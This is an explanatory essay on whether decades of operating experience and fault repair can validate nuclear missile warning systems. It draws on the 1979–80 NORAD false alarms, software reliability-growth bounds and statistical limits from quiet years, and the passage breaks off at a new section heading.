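# Can operating experience validate an automated warning system?

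## What a missile warning system does and what is disputed about its record

A missile attack warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that a state uses to watch for nuclear missiles heading towards its territory. The United States and the Soviet Union built theirs during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia each still run one continuously. A warning lets bomber crews and leaders get clear before the first warheads arrive, and lets a leader order retaliation while the country's own missiles are still undamaged in their silos. Both systems have raised false alarms, but nobody has ever fired a nuclear weapon because of one.

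Defenders of the systems find that history reassuring because engineers traced and repaired the faults behind the alarms, people caught every error in time, and the systems have now run for more than half a century. Critics answer that the failures to worry about are rare and unforeseen, and that no amount of ordinary operation will reveal all of them. The two sides disagree about validation, which means gaining justified confidence that a system meets a stated level of reliability. This is separate from building the system to that level, since a warning system could be extremely reliable without anyone being able to know it.

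### From launch to decision

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate committee that had asked them to investigate, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe the American system as having three parts: sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication lines that analyse and distribute the data, and command posts where officers judge what the data mean. Satellites first detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and computers compare it with the glow of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then track the missile itself. Heat and radar reflection are different physical effects, so a cause that misleads one sensor should rarely mislead the other. This cross-check is called dual phenomenology.

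In 1980 the sensor data went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. Officers at the other three posts could therefore compare NORAD's reports of some threats with data they received directly, but for other threats they depended on NORAD's computers.

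An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) wrote in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that satellites can detect the engine within seconds, processed data are ready within minutes, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain can detect the missile within 15 minutes, about halfway through its flight. The former American diplomat Christopher Ford (2010) estimated in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* that about 20 minutes remain once NORAD has briefed the leadership, and that sending out the orders takes five to ten of them. That leaves the president perhaps ten minutes to decide. If both sets of figures are right, the radar check on the satellites may arrive when half of those ten minutes have passed.

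A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast allows far less warning time. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, says one 1960s radar system could give three to seven minutes' warning of such a launch. The crews who read the sensors also have a deadline for assessing an alarm. In the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, the physicist Frank von Hippel cites Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system. Blair reported that the protocol allowed crews three minutes, and that in the two most frightening episodes they took eight and lost their jobs for it.

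The command posts confer when the data suggest a threat or are ambiguous. The procedure has three levels, and Hart and Goldwater counted how often officers used each over eighteen months.

| Conference | Who takes part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
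| Threat Assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

NORAD's commander ends a Missile Display Conference by judging whether a threat is present. A Threat Assessment Conference also starts the first steps to protect the forces. The four Threat Assessment Conferences in the table had unrelated causes: a falling rocket body that radar misidentified as a submarine-launched missile, simulated attack data in the live computers, a Soviet training launch that seemed to threaten an unusual area, and a failed computer chip. As of October 1980, nobody had convened a Missile Attack Conference.

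The Soviet chain ended differently. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents on accidents exist. In his account, an alarm passed through the early-warning army and the Air Defense Forces to the General Staff, whose duty officer connected the political and military leaders on a dedicated network. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not itself launch anything. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, which it expected to come as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

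### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing in retaliation when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survive.

Firing before enemy missiles land became more attractive as missiles grew more accurate. Silos and command centres cannot move, and once an enemy could hit them reliably, planners worried that a first strike might destroy them. If a country fired in time, the incoming warheads would hit empty silos. American insiders disagreed about the idea. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the physicist and government adviser Richard Garwin thought it would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior Reagan official, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command told Congress, in testimony that Borning quotes, that the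 option was useful because "the enemy cannot be certain it will not be used".

Analysts have long disputed whether the United States has a launch-on-warning *policy*. Ford thinks much of this dispute is unnecessary, because both powers keep the option and neither has committed itself to using it. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, likewise calls it one option among many. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* (2021) stresses that the president can also wait for the explosions and still retaliate. Blair argued that doctrine is a poor guide to practice. He told Congress in the 1980s that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning", because commanders doubted that they could absorb an attack and still respond. Russia's published doctrine of 2020 lists reliable data on an attacking missile launch among the grounds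 for nuclear use, and the 2024 version widens the wording to other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as proof that the option exists and suspects that the option may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

How much can be learned from a warning system's record depends a good deal on the country's launch posture. A country that waits for explosions before retaliating has a last check on its warning system, because no explosion follows a false alarm. Under launch on warning, the sensors and the people reading them are the last check. The absence of a mistaken launch is therefore partly due to procedures under which nobody was going to fire on a warning alone. Years spent under such procedures are weak evidence of how well the same warnings would serve a leader who intended to act on them.

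### Four ways to fail

"The system has proved reliable" can mean at least four things, and the evidence is excellent, poor or non-existent depending on which is meant.

A false indication occurs when a sensor or computer reports a threat that is not there, whether or not anyone acts on it. False indications are common, and nobody defends the system as reliable in the sense of avoiding them. Hart and Goldwater describe sorting them from real indications as daily work. The routine conferences in the table are an imperfect guide to how often they occur, since many dealt with real launches that threatened nobody or with changes to the sensors. NORAD estimated that faults inside the computers and communication lines added two or three false indications a year. It had to estimate because it kept no records of them before June 1980.

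A false alarm is a false indication serious enough that people have to assess it as a possible attack. Reliability here could mean that such alarms are rare or that people always recognize them as false, and the defenders mostly mean the second.

A mistaken launch, in which weapons are fired because someone believed a false alarm, has never occurred. That record is the combined result of the sensors, computers, officers, political leaders and launch posture, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Locks and codes contributed little. When Costlow listed the devices that prevent an unauthorised launch, von Hippel (2024) replied in *The Author Responds* that he had been writing about a different danger, a properly authorised launch that the president orders in error.

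The fourth failure is the missed attack, a real attack that the system does not report. The count is again zero, but there have been no attacks to miss. Other countries' missile tests exercise the sensors to some extent on single launches or small groups, but nothing has exercised them on a massed attack. Hart and Goldwater raised a worse possibility, that a real attack might follow a burst of erroneous data, and wondered whether officers still looking for the source of the error would recognise the attack.

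Engineers can reduce false alarms by making a detector less sensitive, but this increases the risk of missing an attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automation in nuclear forces, calls these errors false positives and false negatives. Switching the sensors off would eliminate false alarms entirely. Similarly, because every alarm so far has been false, an officer who dismissed all of them unread would have a flawless record. The record of false alarms caught so far therefore cannot show that the same officers would recognise a true one.

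### The case from experience

The strongest argument from operating experience is that missile warning systems have been in continuous service since the early 1960s, and no error has got past the people whose job was to catch it. The systems have been exposed to rocket debris, sunlight, operators' mistakes and broken electronics, in both quiet and tense years. After the serious alarms, investigators looked for the cause and engineers changed the equipment or the procedures, so fewer faults remain. On this argument, anything that got past those people now would have to be worse than everything that has happened in six decades.

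Officials have argued for much of this. After the alarms of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people had recognized the electronics' errors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown went further in a memorandum to President Carter, later excerpted in Time, writing that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the repairs, which changed messages and error checks, "should prevent" alarms like those of June 1980.

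Strategists have since made a broader version of this claim. Peter Huessy, who defends the land-based missile force, calls talk of near misses "greatly exaggerated". In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, he points out that there had never been a Missile Attack Conference, and adds that nobody he has met in nearly forty years of nuclear seminars knows of a later one. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and, with rare exceptions, credited the outcome to prudence, where others had credited luck.

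Yet these officials stop short of claiming that correcting known faults has made the system safe to rely on. Hart and Goldwater wrote that false alerts would happen again. Brown warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert", and rested his confidence on people. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, came closest to the claim in a letter of March 1980, which reported "stringent safeguards" against a repetition of the previous November's alarm, but a different fault caused another alarm less than three months later. Otherwise the claim appears mainly in the words of its critics. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan held that defence officials had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof". In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Bracken writes that officials respond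 to each alarm with assurances that the faults have been fixed, that nobody wants an accidental war, and that a human being is always in the loop.

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, found those assurances convincing but limited. He put the likelihood of war from a single failure at "very, very low in peacetime", and thought it had fallen over twenty-five years because of the added checks. Borning agreed that in 1979 and 1980 the United States was "nowhere near to launching its missiles". Podvig, who is no defender of the Soviet system, calls the danger of its best-known false alarm, in 1983, "somewhat exaggerated". So the critics' case does not depend on the known incidents having come close to causing a war.

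### Borning's counterclaim

Borning argued that a written specification, which states what a system should do in each situation, is not enough to justify confidence in a missile warning system. The people writing it would have to foresee every circumstance the system might meet, which he thought unrealistic for anything so complex. He accepted only one source of confidence, a considerable period of testing "under conditions of actual use". For a warning system, the most important of those conditions is a crisis with both sides on high alert, and nobody can responsibly stage a series of such crises as a test.

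Borning argued that there is considerable doubt whether the systems can be made reliable enough, and that a system whose failure could help start a nuclear war must meet a higher standard than any other. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the systems, and he did not try to prove that they would fail. Much of the dispute is about that burden, which is why both sides can cite the same facts. For example, the Missile Attack Conference has never met, which Huessy takes to show how far the world has stayed from disaster and Borning takes to show that the top level of the procedure has never been tried.

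Ford borrows Sagan's name for the difficulty, "the catch 22 of close calls". A caught error may show that the safeguards work, or that disaster has only been delayed. Pelopidas, in *Too Close for Comfort*, a study of near nuclear use, looked at much the same history as Tertrais and judged that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". More incidents of the same kind will not settle the matter, because each side can interpret them as support for its view.

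Examining the inference itself is more promising. A defender who argues that the system can be relied on because it has run for decades without a mistaken launch has to answer five questions.

1. When engineers remove the cause of a false alarm, does the whole system become less likely to fail, or only less likely to fail in that way again? Four years after its hopeful review, GAO told Congress that "the false events have not stopped".
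2. How much can a run of years without a disaster prove about an event that ought to be far rarer than once in such a run? And whose years are they? NORAD conceived its 1980 computer system in 1968, brought it into service in 1979, and already had plans to replace its parts over the following eight years.
3. Do results from peacetime carry over to a crisis, when the forces, the flow of messages and the expectations of the people on duty all change together?
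4. Could the designers have listed the circumstances that matter, and if they could not, how would anyone find out what is missing from the list?
5. Are the second sensor and the human judge independent of the first sensor's error, or could one event mislead them all in the few minutes they have?

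## How correcting past failures improves a system

The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 are the best-documented cases in which engineers repaired a missile warning system after it failed. Official reports describe the faults and the repairs, and auditors followed the same computers for most of the next decade. If correcting faults justifies confidence in a warning system, it should do so in these cases.

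### November 1979: a test reaches the live displays

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the other three command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The picture was convincing because it came from a simulation of such an attack, which had somehow reached the live displays while NORAD was testing software on its main computer system, 427M. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's flying command post, without him on board. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that bomber crews went to their aircraft and that staff at radar sites told NORAD they could see no missiles. The alert lasted six minutes.

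The simulated attack came from software under test, and NORAD could never reproduce how it had reached the displays. When General Hartinger wrote his reassuring letter the following March, he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and many later accounts repeat that story, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

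NORAD's staff had seen the danger of testing on the live system and had recommended a separate computer for tests, but their superiors had refused it for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force found $16 million for a test centre in Colorado Springs, with computers equivalent to those in the mountain but not connected to them. GAO concluded that this type of alarm "should not recur". Physical separation was a good repair because it blocks every route from the test to the displays, including the one nobody had managed to trace.

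### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. But the duty controller had instructions to act on any indication of attack, and the bomber crews soon started their engines.

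According to Hart and Goldwater, the display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Next the display showed incoming land-based missiles, and some time later a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched ones. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Missile Display Conference and then a Threat Assessment Conference, the second mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference's routine precautions went ahead anyway, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off from Hawaii after NORAD's commander had declared the warning false.

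Officers disbelieved the warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different figures. NORAD then kept its equipment in the same configuration to see whether the error would return. It returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Even the best-known story about these alarms has an uncertain date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting a Soviet attack, then a second call reporting that it involved 2,200 missiles. He was about a minute from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the time of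 the first call.

Engineers traced the June alarms to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a multiplexer, the machine that put NORAD's results into messages and sent them to the other command posts. To show that the lines were open, the multiplexer constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, which appeared at random in different parts of the messages and at different command posts. (Accounts that mention random digits, including Borning's, are slightly inaccurate.) The messages carried none of the standard error checks, and NORAD's officers had no display of what their own machine was sending.

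There were two faults. One was ordinary wear in a component. The other was a design fault, a mistake that causes failure whenever certain conditions occur. The designers had built a link on which one worn-out component could produce an attack report, but the mistake had no effect until a chip failed.

A new chip would have fixed only the first fault. NORAD also changed the line-checking messages so they no longer resembled attack reports, and added programs that compared each outgoing message with the input. It gave its officers a display of outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The Air Force also checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected wiring errors that had not yet caused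 an alarm.

Several of these changes reduce a whole class of failures, because any fault that corrupts a line-checking message is now much less likely to look like an attack, whichever component causes it. But the changes to the messages do not prevent errors in the satellites and radars themselves. GAO accepted that the sensors could produce false launch reports again, "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

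The diagnosis was also less certain than "traced to a chip" suggests. Four laboratories and contractors examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as the cause of the failure. In July 1980, Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

### The auditors return

In 1985, when the repairs had been in place for several years, Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the deficiencies behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms but that false events continued. This is limited evidence against the repairs because Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, did not count or describe the events. According to the National Security Archive, Blair found that warning failures after 1980 did not lead to alert measures. Serious alarms may well have become rarer while minor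 ones continued, which is roughly what we would expect if the repairs had worked.

More worryingly, Bowsher also found that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts did not process data identically, so the same sensor readings could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. In June 1980, a mismatch between the displays had been one of the three signs that the reported attack was false. A mismatch is weaker evidence of a false alarm if it can also occur during a real attack.

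By then, the 427M computers were meant to be temporary. In 1982 the Defense Department had promised to replace them by 1987, but by 1985 the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) reported that NORAD was making some spare parts for obsolete machines that controlled its displays and taking others from retired computers. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reported that no phase of the five modernisation programmes was in operation after almost eight years of work.

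### Why each correction removes less

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people remove the faults they find in use. Engineers can often measure and predict this growth, but it slows down however well they work.

Suppose a system has ten faults that each cause a failure about once a year and another ten that each cause one about once a century. At first the system fails about ten times a year. Within a few years engineers will probably have found and removed the whole first group, cutting the failure rate by 99 percent. The remaining faults together cause about one failure a decade, so the engineers will wait about ten years for their next chance to find and remove one. Removing it will cut the remaining failure rate by only a tenth.

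Real software behaves much like this. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give test data from a military command-and-control system that engineers tried to repair after each failure. A statistical model periodically estimated the mean time to the next failure.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
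|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini consistently saw the same diminishing returns in their other work. They argue that a better statistical model would not help, because a system that rarely fails provides too little information about its remaining faults.

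They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. No single machine runs long enough to measure such a rate, but many copies running at once can accumulate thousands of years between them. A national warning system is close to being a single copy, so a fault this rare has about a 1.2 percent chance of appearing in 60 years. If the system had a hundred such faults, together they would cause a failure about once in 50 years, and 60 years of careful repair would be expected to remove about one of them.

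### A ceiling on the failure rate

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, two British specialists in software safety, found a way to calculate how much reliability a long period of repair can guarantee. Their derivation, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, is short.

Take one fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per year, and suppose that engineers remove it the first time it shows itself. The probability that it is still there after T years is e^(−λT), where e is the constant 2.718. A fault can only do harm if it is still there, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after T years is

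λ × e^(−λT).

This contribution is small if λ is large, because the fault has almost certainly shown itself and gone. It is also small if λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever matters. The worst case lies between them. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = 1/T, a fault that causes a failure about once in the whole period observed. Substituting this back gives a contribution of 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more than that, whatever its rate, so a system that began with N faults has an expected failure rate after T years of at most

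N/(eT).

For 100 faults and 60 years, this is 100/(2.718 × 60), or about 0.6 failures a year. That is about one failure every 20 months, after 60 years in which engineers repaired every fault perfectly as soon as it appeared.

The figure is an upper bound, and the true failure rate could be far lower. The true rate would be that high only if all the faults had the single worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high, which would still mean a failure about every seven years. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a tighter upper bound by assuming more about how the rates are distributed.

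Most of these failures would also be harmless, since N counts every fault. Limiting the rate of false alarms alone would require counting only the faults that can cause them. The number of such faults is hard to know, but having only a hundred faults of all kinds would be a very good result for NORAD's system, which had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions.

If a system starts with a single fault, the ceiling on its failure rate after 60 years is 1/(2.718 × 60), or about one failure in 163 years. By this method, a history of finding and fixing faults therefore cannot assure the public that a particular failure will happen less than once in 10,000 years, even if there was only one fault to find. That assurance would have to come from knowing that the system had no such fault.

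The result depends on knowing N and on three other assumptions. Removing one fault must not change the failure rates of the others. The rates must stay constant, which means the system keeps meeting the same mix of conditions. Engineers must detect and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure.

Bishop and Bloomfield examine what happens when these assumptions fail. If a fault has to cause several failures before anyone identifies it, the ceiling rises in proportion. Wright attributes a minor alarm on 28 May 1980 to the same chip as the two in June, so the unchecked message format caused three alarms before NORAD corrected it. If three failures per fault were typical, the ceiling for 100 faults would be 1.8 failures a year. If conditions change, the operating time for any newly used part of the system is counted again from zero. A crisis might be such a change for a warning system.

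Components that wear out are a separate problem. The NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* describes systems whose early failures taper off, leaving a constant failure rate. Correcting designs does not prevent the remaining failures. NORAD could make a failed chip harmless, but chips would still fail, especially in computers that their manufacturer no longer supported.

### Bishop's reply: count the accidents

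Bishop has since made a better case for the value of repair. Testing can typically show only that a flight-control or similar system fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. He calculates that if airliners were no more reliable than that, the world would have about 500,000 fatal crashes a year. It has about 40, so a system can be much more reliable than anyone could demonstrate beforehand.

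In Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, the proposal is to stop asking how often software fails and ask how many times it can fail before people have fixed it. Suppose that each failure gives engineers a probability p of finding and removing the fault responsible. The fault will then cause 1/p failures on average, however long the system runs. If a proportion a of failures lead to an accident, N faults will cause at most

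N × a/p

accidents over the system's whole life. The failure rate has dropped out of the formula. A rare fault takes longer to cause its failures, but it does not cause more of them.

In Bishop's example, an aircraft system has one dangerous fault, engineers have a one-in-ten chance of fixing it after each failure, and one failure in a thousand causes a crash. Over the life of the whole fleet, the expected totals are ten failures and 0.01 crashes. This assumes that the airlines ground the fleet after each failure until the repair attempt is over. If they keep flying during a three-month repair, the expected number of crashes roughly doubles.

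Defenders of warning systems need this argument because it explains how repairs can limit the total danger even though the rarest faults remain undiscovered. Bishop notes that regulators do not currently accept such arguments, partly because the first users may bear a higher risk than later ones.

Applied to missile warning, the argument has two further weaknesses. First, a country cannot take its warning system out of service after a failure. In June 1980, NORAD kept the suspect configuration running so that the fault would recur. Second, the result depends heavily on a, which here is the probability that a failure ends in a mistaken launch. With 100 faults that can each cause a false alarm, and an even chance of fixing each one after it does, the formula allows 200 false alarms. The expected number of mistaken launches is then 0.2 if one false alarm in a thousand leads to a launch, and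 0.0002 if one in a million does. Repair limits the number of false alarms, but the estimate of the danger depends almost entirely on a, which reflects human judgement and which nobody has measured.

The total also starts again with each new generation of equipment, because replacement computers bring new faults. Postponing the replacement of 427M kept in service a system whose faults engineers had been removing for years, but it relied on parts that nobody made any more.

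### Repairs that add faults

A repair can introduce a new fault, as happened before the first space shuttle launch in 1981. The shuttle had four main flight computers running the same software and a fifth running different software as a backup. According to Borning, programmers' correction of an earlier timing error created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when the crew switched them on. This happened just before the planned launch, and NASA had to delay it. The fault was in how the four main computers were kept in step, and they were there to make the shuttle more reliable.

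Borning also quotes an estimate that between 20 and 50 percent of software corrections introduce a new error. If so, removing 100 original faults would take between 125 and 200 repairs, counting the repairs to earlier repairs. The new faults may be worse than the old ones, because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much damage a bad correction can do. To be sure that a repair hasn't made a system less reliable, one has to run the system for a long time and see no failure caused by the repair.

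Bishop and Bloomfield are less worried about faults introduced by repairs. They count a new fault's operating time from the day of the repair, so after enough further operation its worst possible contribution is about the same as that of the fault it replaced. They are right if the system runs long enough after the repair, but a warning system under constant modification always has some recent changes with little operating time. In the mid-1980s, many changes to NORAD's software took 18 to 24 months, and according to an Air Force document that GAO quotes, the tangled design made each change riskier than necessary.

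Improving the system or diagnosing its faults can be risky, and such work produced two of the three serious computer alarms of 1979 and 1980. The November 1979 alarm came from a test of new software, and the 6 June 1980 alarm came from the search for the cause of the alarm on 3 June.

### Do the organisations learn?

The calculations above treat repair after a failure as automatic. In practice, an organisation has to notice the failure, admit it and pay for the remedy. Social scientists have long disagreed about how well organisations that run dangerous technology can do this.

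Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed the pessimistic view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems have so many interacting parts that nobody can anticipate every combination of small failures. If such a system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly sets off the next, operators may have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because they follow from the system's structure and will happen occasionally however careful its operators are. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Borning thought this description fitted nuclear command systems.

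The optimists are known as high-reliability theorists. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control to learn why some organisations that do hazardous work have so few accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, people who check one another's work, constant training, and a habit of treating small errors as warnings. On this view, a false alarm is useful because a good organisation can use it to find what to fix.

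Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and largely supported Perrow's. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were symptoms of flaws in the design of the command system, and that officials preferred to blame a chip or a person who used the wrong tape. He also found that the State Department gave its NATO allies a false explanation of why fighters had taken off in November 1979. An organisation that misdescribes a failure to others may find it harder to learn from that failure.

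NORAD's record supports both sides. It launched no fighters in June 1980, so it had probably learned something from the November 1979 alarm. After the first June alarm, the command posts kept a telephone line open between them, and within months NORAD had changed its messages, displays and procedures. The Berkeley group described this kind of fast, competent learning. On the other hand, NORAD's own staff had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm and had not received one. GAO had warned about the 427M system since 1978, but the Air Force accepted it in September 1979 with its deficiencies uncorrected, two months before the simulated attack appeared on the screens. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained at the time of a "complacency" about false alerts.

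NORAD corrected recent failures quickly but was slow to act on problems that had not yet caused an alarm. This approach works much better for frequent failures than for rare ones. The high-reliability theorists' main examples also get regular practice with quick feedback, which missile warning lacks. An aircraft carrier's crew lands planes every day and soon learns whether each landing was good, while warning crews get such practice only with false indications.

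A later incident shows that a lesson from one failure may not be applied elsewhere. On the morning of 13 January 2018, during a shift change at Hawaii's emergency management agency, a supervisor held an unannounced drill by telephoning staff and pretending to be a US Pacific Command officer. State officials said that he began and ended with the word "exercise", but also said "this is not a drill". One employee believed him. The employee selected the real alert instead of the test alert on his computer, then clicked through a confirmation screen. At 8:08 a.m. people across Hawaii received phone alerts warning of an incoming ballistic missile and instructing them to take shelter.

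Officials established within two minutes that there was no missile, but the correction did not reach people's phones until 38 minutes after the alert. This was because the agency had no ready-made way to withdraw an alert and thought it needed federal permission. It had held 26 drills beforehand, evidently without practising what to do if it sent an alert by mistake.

In both the 1979 NORAD incident and the 2018 Hawaii incident, people ran an exercise on the same equipment that would carry a real warning. The errors were different, since a computer system let a simulation through in 1979 and a person misunderstood a telephone call in 2018. After 1979 the Air Force spent $16 million on separating exercises from real warnings at NORAD. Nearly forty years later, the two were options on the same menu in Hawaii. This is not evidence that NORAD's repairs failed, because Hawaii's agency warned civilians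 and had no part in launching weapons.

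## What years without a disaster can prove

Defenders of warning systems usually put more weight on the absence of a mistaken launch than on the repairs. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much such an absence can prove. This calculation favors operating experience because it assumes that future years will resemble past ones, with the same mix of quiet and tense periods.

### An upper bound from quiet years

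Suppose that mistaken launches occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability that none occurs in T years is then e^(−λT). A high rate makes a long quiet run unlikely, so a long quiet run is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians exclude any rate at which the run they observed would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate they cannot exclude satisfies

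e^(−λT) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives λT = 2.996, so

λ ≈ 3/T.

Counting from 1960, the United States has gone 66 years without a mistaken launch. The upper bound is 3/66, or about 4.5 percent a year, which would mean one mistaken launch every 22 years on average. By the same formula, it would take 30,000 years without a mistaken launch to support a claim of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers also use this formula, with miles in place of years, to calculate how far self-driving cars must travel to be proven safe.

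The true rate could be a thousand times lower than 4.5 percent and the record would look the same, so the 4.5 percent is not an estimate of the danger.

| True rate of mistaken launches | Chance of 66 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 a year | 0.1% |
| 1 in 22 a year | 5% |
| 1 in 100 a year | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 99% |

The record is strong evidence against the first rate in the table. It does very little to distinguish between the last two, because 66 years without a disaster would be likely at either rate, even though one is ten times as high as the other.

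If the Soviet and Russian system contributes another 50 years of experience, the total is 116 system-years and the bound for each system falls to 2.6 percent a year. But because the world has two such systems, that bound still allows about one mistaken launch every 19 years.

### Counting alarms instead of years

A defender can reply that we should count alarms instead of years, because a day when the sensors detect nothing doesn't test the system. Every alarm is a trial in which people could have made the fatal mistake, and there have been many. An often-quoted figure is 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States between 1977 and 1984.

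*Let's go No-LOW*, a 2004 article on launch on warning, attributes this number to a 1986 newsletter from the Center for Defense Information, a research group. According to the group, more than 5 percent of the indications were serious enough to need a second look.

The figure of 20,784 for 1977 to 1984 is genuine but probably mislabelled. It averages about 2,600 a year, and the only official count close to that is Hart and Goldwater's count of routine Missile Display Conferences, which averaged about 2,500 a year in 1979 and early 1980. Conferences over possible threats were much rarer. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses annual counts of these conferences for 1977 to 1983, which range from 43 to 255 and add up to 999. If the 1984 count fell within the same range, the eight-year total was between 1,042 and 1,254, or 5 to 6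 percent of 20,784.

That closely matches the "more than 5 percent," so 20,784 is very likely the total number of Missile Display Conferences, and the ones needing a second look were those held over possible threats. Many of the others were not strictly false indications, since they concerned real but harmless events or changes to the sensors.

Suppose, though, that all 20,784 alarms were fair trials. The rule for years also works for trials, so no launch in 20,784 trials puts the chance of a launch per alarm below 3/20,784, or about 1 in 7,000. That is far lower than 4.5 percent, but it doesn't lower the limit on yearly risk. At about 2,600 alarms a year, a 1 in 7,000 chance per alarm adds up to about 0.37 launches a year, the same as the limit of 3/8 from eight years without a launch.

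The agreement is no coincidence. With n alarms in T years, the bound per alarm is 3/n and the number of alarms per year is n/T. Multiplying them gives

3/n × n/T = 3/T,

and n has disappeared. Counting only the thousand or so serious conferences gives a much worse bound per alarm, about 1 in 350, and the same bound per year. Somebody who counted every flicker on every screen could make the chance per trial look as small as they liked without learning anything more about the risk of a launch.

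Counting alarms, unlike counting years, takes into account any reduction in how often alarms occur. If engineers cut the number of future alarms to a tenth, and the chance that any one of them leads to a launch stays the same, the annual bound also falls to a tenth. That chance might rise, however, because officers who rarely see an alarm may take the next one more seriously.

### Breaking the disaster into steps

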